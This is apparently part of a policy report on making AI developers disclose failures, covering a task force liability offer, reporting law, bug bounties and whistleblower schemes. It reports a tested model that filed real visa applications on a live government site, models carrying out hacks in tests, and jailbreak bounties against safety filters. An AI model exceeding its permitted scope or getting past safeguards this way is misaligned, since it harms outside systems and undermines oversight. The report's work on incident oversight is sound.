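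Wider reporting duties still leave developers with a reason to avoid learning about failures. A developer can report only the near misses it notices, so it could reduce what it has to report by monitoring its agents less closely. Developers that must report near misses should therefore also be required to monitor their agents.

Some developers already report more than the law requires. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but looked for the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department did not process any of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself told the government about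 the episode and other unintended actions by its models.

This shows that a developer will sometimes volunteer bad news, but it is weak evidence that developers would disclose their worst failures. The applications did little damage, so Anthropic had fairly little to lose by admitting to them. It was also about to sell shares, and hiding problems from investors at that point is a considerable risk.

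Trump's AI task force responded by demanding immediate disclosure of incidents and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of its planned reporting system. Three federal agencies published advice on preparing for incidents during training, but following it is voluntary.

### What the task force offered in November

On 12 November 2026, the task force switched from threats to leniency, but news reports disagree about who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report in Arabic, says the offer was to AI companies. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the task force had advised government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers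 of unspecified consequences if they failed to report.

A Reuters report published by CNA cites an administration statement that the task force discussed how other businesses, such as banks and energy suppliers, could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. According to the statement, Michael spoke separately about national standards for incident reports by AI developers.

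Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also describes relief for victims. The task force encouraged regulators not to punish companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, and referred to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) instead interprets the relief as covering AI companies whose own models carry out attacks.

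The wording Geller quotes fits the victims of an attack much better than the developer of the model behind it. A hospital that loses patient records to an AI agent could therefore expect some leniency, but the agent's developer could not count on any. The developer might qualify if someone used AI to break into its own systems.

The promise is also not binding, because the task force is a group of advisers. It encouraged agencies to hold back but did not change any law. Its advice cannot stop states from bringing cases or victims from suing. After the meeting, IBTimes UK reported that the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting requirements and that the task force had not said whether new rules would follow.

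Politics makes the offer even less reliable. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules because frontier models had carried out hacks during tests. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so a developer that discloses a failure in December could face an investigation within weeks.

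This doubt raises the expected cost of reporting. Suppose reporting a failure would cost a developer $2 million if it receives the promised relief and $12 million if it doesn't. If the developer thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, its expected cost is $7 million. At that cost, the developer in the earlier example would report a failure it already knew about but would not search for others. A binding promise would make searching worthwhile too.

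Congress has made a firmer promise, but only for reports of digital threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 legally protects companies that voluntarily share such information. But Congress extended the law only briefly in September, and it was due to lapse in early December. A developer considering disclosure needs protection for as long as it might face lawsuits. An authority could attach the protection permanently to each report, so that a developer that reported in the twelfth month would be as safe as one that reported in the first.

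The relief should also depend on reporting. If regulators are lenient with every company that suffers an AI attack, including those that don't report it, they give up the penalty that makes concealment risky.

### Paying outsiders to find failures

A sponsor can raise the chance of discovery by offering a bounty, a payment to anyone who finds a failure. This works even if the developer never joins the scheme. In the example, if the chance of discovery rose from 20% to 30%, the developer would report a known failure when reporting cost up to $15 million, rather than $10 million. It would also search for failures when reporting cost up to $7 million, rather than $4 million.

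In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, offered the public a bounty for clear and reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Its report, *Misalignment Bounty* (2025), lists 295 submissions and nine awards. If an expert spent two hours on each submission, the review would take 590 hours, or about 66 hours for each winner. A sponsor therefore has to budget for judges as well as prizes.

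Requiring reproducible cases keeps judging manageable, because judges can rerun an example instead of arguing about what happened. However, it makes the bounty less suitable for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. The nine winning cases also cannot show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because contestants were looking for situations that would cause misbehavior.

Developers run bounties of their own, mostly for ways around their safeguards. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get answers about chemical weapons past a new set of filters. It estimated that 339 participants spent 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid $55,000, or about $15 per hour of work. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards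 on a range of dangerous questions.

These bounties help developers fix their models but do less to inform anyone else. OpenAI required participants in its 2025 biology bounties to sign confidentiality agreements, so a developer can learn of a new failure this way and still conceal it. A sponsor could pay part of the cost on condition that each finding goes to an authority after, say, 90 days, giving the developer time to fix the problem first.

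Outside researchers also need protection from the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who test their models in good faith. A sponsor could require this promise from any developer it funds.

Even with a generous bounty, outsiders can find failures only in systems they can use, and the Hugging Face attack involved a prototype that OpenAI had kept inside the company. A sponsor could instead pay researchers who trace an attack to the developer responsible, since independent researchers have already uncovered some of these incidents without such a reward. The sponsor would need to define acceptable evidence carefully, because a false accusation could seriously harm a developer.

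Employees are the other people likely to know about failures in internal systems. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. A similar scheme for AI would need penalties to fund it, but in most of the United States a developer breaks no law by keeping quiet about a dangerous test result. Until that changes, a sponsor would have to pay employees who disclose such results from its own budget.
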